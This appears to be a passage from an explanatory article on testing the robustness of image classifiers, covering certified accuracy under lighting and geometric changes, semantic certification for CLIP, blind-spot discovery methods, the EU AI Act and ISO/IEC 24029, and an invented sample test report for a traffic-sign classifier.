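| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation, ±30 degrees | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
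| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness, the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack are nearly equal, which leaves almost no doubt about how the classifier behaves. For rotation, they differ by 7.4 points, representing photographs for which the team found no failure but couldn't rule one out. The scaling row shows that obtaining a certificate can reduce accuracy. Under attack, the ordinary network classified 49.8% of the photographs correctly, far more than the smoothed one, but it has no guarantee.

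Li and colleagues estimate the probabilities by sampling up to 100,000 random settings per picture, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. It also applies to the formulas, not to real changes in lighting. Only the contrast formula multiplies pixel values as a stronger light would, and neither formula accounts for bright areas turning plain white in a real camera.

### Certifying a change described in words

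No known formula makes a dumpling in a picture more triangular. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLIP compares when it matches a picture with a label. The picture's embedding is written $z$.

The method takes two descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings define a flat plane. The method splits $z$ into a part in this plane, of length $r$, and a remainder $z_\perp$, then turns the first part through an angle $\varphi$ and leaves the remainder alone:

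$$\gamma(\varphi) = r(\cos\varphi\, e_1 + \sin\varphi\, e_2) + z_\perp$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two directions at right angles in the plane. The lead of one label over another then has the form $A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C$, with constants that are easy to compute. Setting this to zero gives the exact angles at which the answer can change. If $A = 0.05$, $B = -0.10$ and $C = 0$, for example, the lead disappears when $\tan\varphi = 0.5$, at about 27 degrees. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP's answer stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way towards "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

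This calculation is exact, but it uses no altered pictures. It guarantees CLIP's answer at points along a path between embeddings, and the embeddings of real photographs of increasingly triangular dumplings may not follow that path. Yang and colleagues can extend the guarantee to everything within a distance $\delta$ of the path, but they leave the user to choose $\delta$ and don't estimate how large it needs to be for real images. CLIP's poor results on Delisle and Perona's single edits are a reason to doubt that a direction in text always corresponds to the same change in a picture.

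The researchers checked the path against sequences of real or generated pictures in which the property gradually changes. They measured the share of each path over which the answer stays the same, and averaged the differences. For car colour, the average difference was 11.3 points, compared with 32.8 for an older method that draws a straight line between two pictures. For aircraft viewpoint it was still 26.8 points, and for aircraft backgrounds the older method did slightly better.

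Even the good results are limited evidence. CLIP helped order the real photographs, so the reference wasn't independent of the model under test. The researchers acknowledge that several differences of exactly zero may come from cases where the answer never changed. The method may help suggest which changes to test with real pictures, but it offers much less assurance than a TSS certificate, although both have the same name.

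### From single errors to a named weakness

A list of 500 failures does little to help a developer decide which photographs to collect next. Blind-spot discovery methods look for groups of model errors that share a describable property. These groups can be misleading, as the zebra example showed, so the methods need testing too.

Plumb and colleagues built a test called SpotCheck, in which the true blind spots are known in advance. It generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains a network to say whether a square is present. Training pictures with a chosen combination of properties, such as a square together with a circle, get the wrong label. The network's accuracy is then close to zero on pictures with that combination, which form the blind spot, and about 99% elsewhere. A discovery method must find the blind spots using only the network and correctly labelled pictures. Its discovery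 rate is the share of true blind spots that it finds, and its false discovery rate is the share of its reported groups that match none of them. Nobody can compute the false discovery rate on ordinary photographs, because nobody has a complete list of the true blind spots.

The team's method, PlaneSpot, arranges pictures on a two-dimensional map according to the network's internal features, then groups pictures that lie close together and receive similar confidence. It ranks the groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A group of 10 pictures with 9 errors scores 8.1, while a group of 100 with 40 errors scores 16, so the larger group ranks first. PlaneSpot matched or beat the earlier methods in many of the tests.

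Someone still has to look at a group, describe it, and check the description on new pictures. New pictures are needed because a search through many groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. If a tester compares 200 harmless groups with the rest of the data and accepts anything significant at the 5% level, about ten will look like blind spots. Semantic tests make new pictures easy to obtain. If the errors seem to involve yellow light from below, a tester can render new objects under that light, and then under white light from the same place. Testers will be unable to describe some failures, as Madan and colleagues found when they sorted errors by camera position.

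### What the law and the standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act doesn't set a minimum robustness score. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. It also requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the provider has tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For a camera system, these seem to include poor light, but the Act doesn't list particular changes to test.

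The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. Neither part specifies which changes of light or viewpoint a vision model must withstand. A developer could follow both documents and still choose an easy test, so the details of the test report are important.

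### What a test report should state

A useful report lets a reader work out what the testers showed the model, how hard they looked for failures, and whether people could do the task. The table gives invented entries for a traffic-sign classifier.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Name the sign in a cropped photograph from a car's camera |
| Change | One shadow with a sharp edge, which multiplies lightness by 0.3 to 0.7 |
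| Basis for the range | Measurements from 400 photographs of real shadows |
| Training | The training pictures contained no artificial shadows |
| Unaltered pictures | The model named 985 of 1,000 signs correctly |
| Random draws | With one random shadow on each sign, it named 962 of the 1,000 |
| Search | With 200 tries per sign, the search caused errors on 610 of the 985 |
| Certificate | None |
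| Human check | People named 996 of the randomly shaded signs and 590 of the 610 failures |
| Editing check | The same software, with no shadow, left 984 signs correctly named |
| Named weakness | On 200 new photographs with a shadow across the first digit of a speed limit, the model made 82 errors |

The error rate estimated from the random draws is 3.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.8% to 5.2%. This estimate applies to ordinary driving only if the random shadows resemble real ones. The developer can use the last row to identify what to fix.

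A report should also give accuracy for each type of change separately. A classifier that is right 90% of the time in both shadow and fog has the same average as one that is right 99% of the time in shadow and 81% in fog. The first is safer on a route with frequent fog, while the second is safer in a dry, sunny region.
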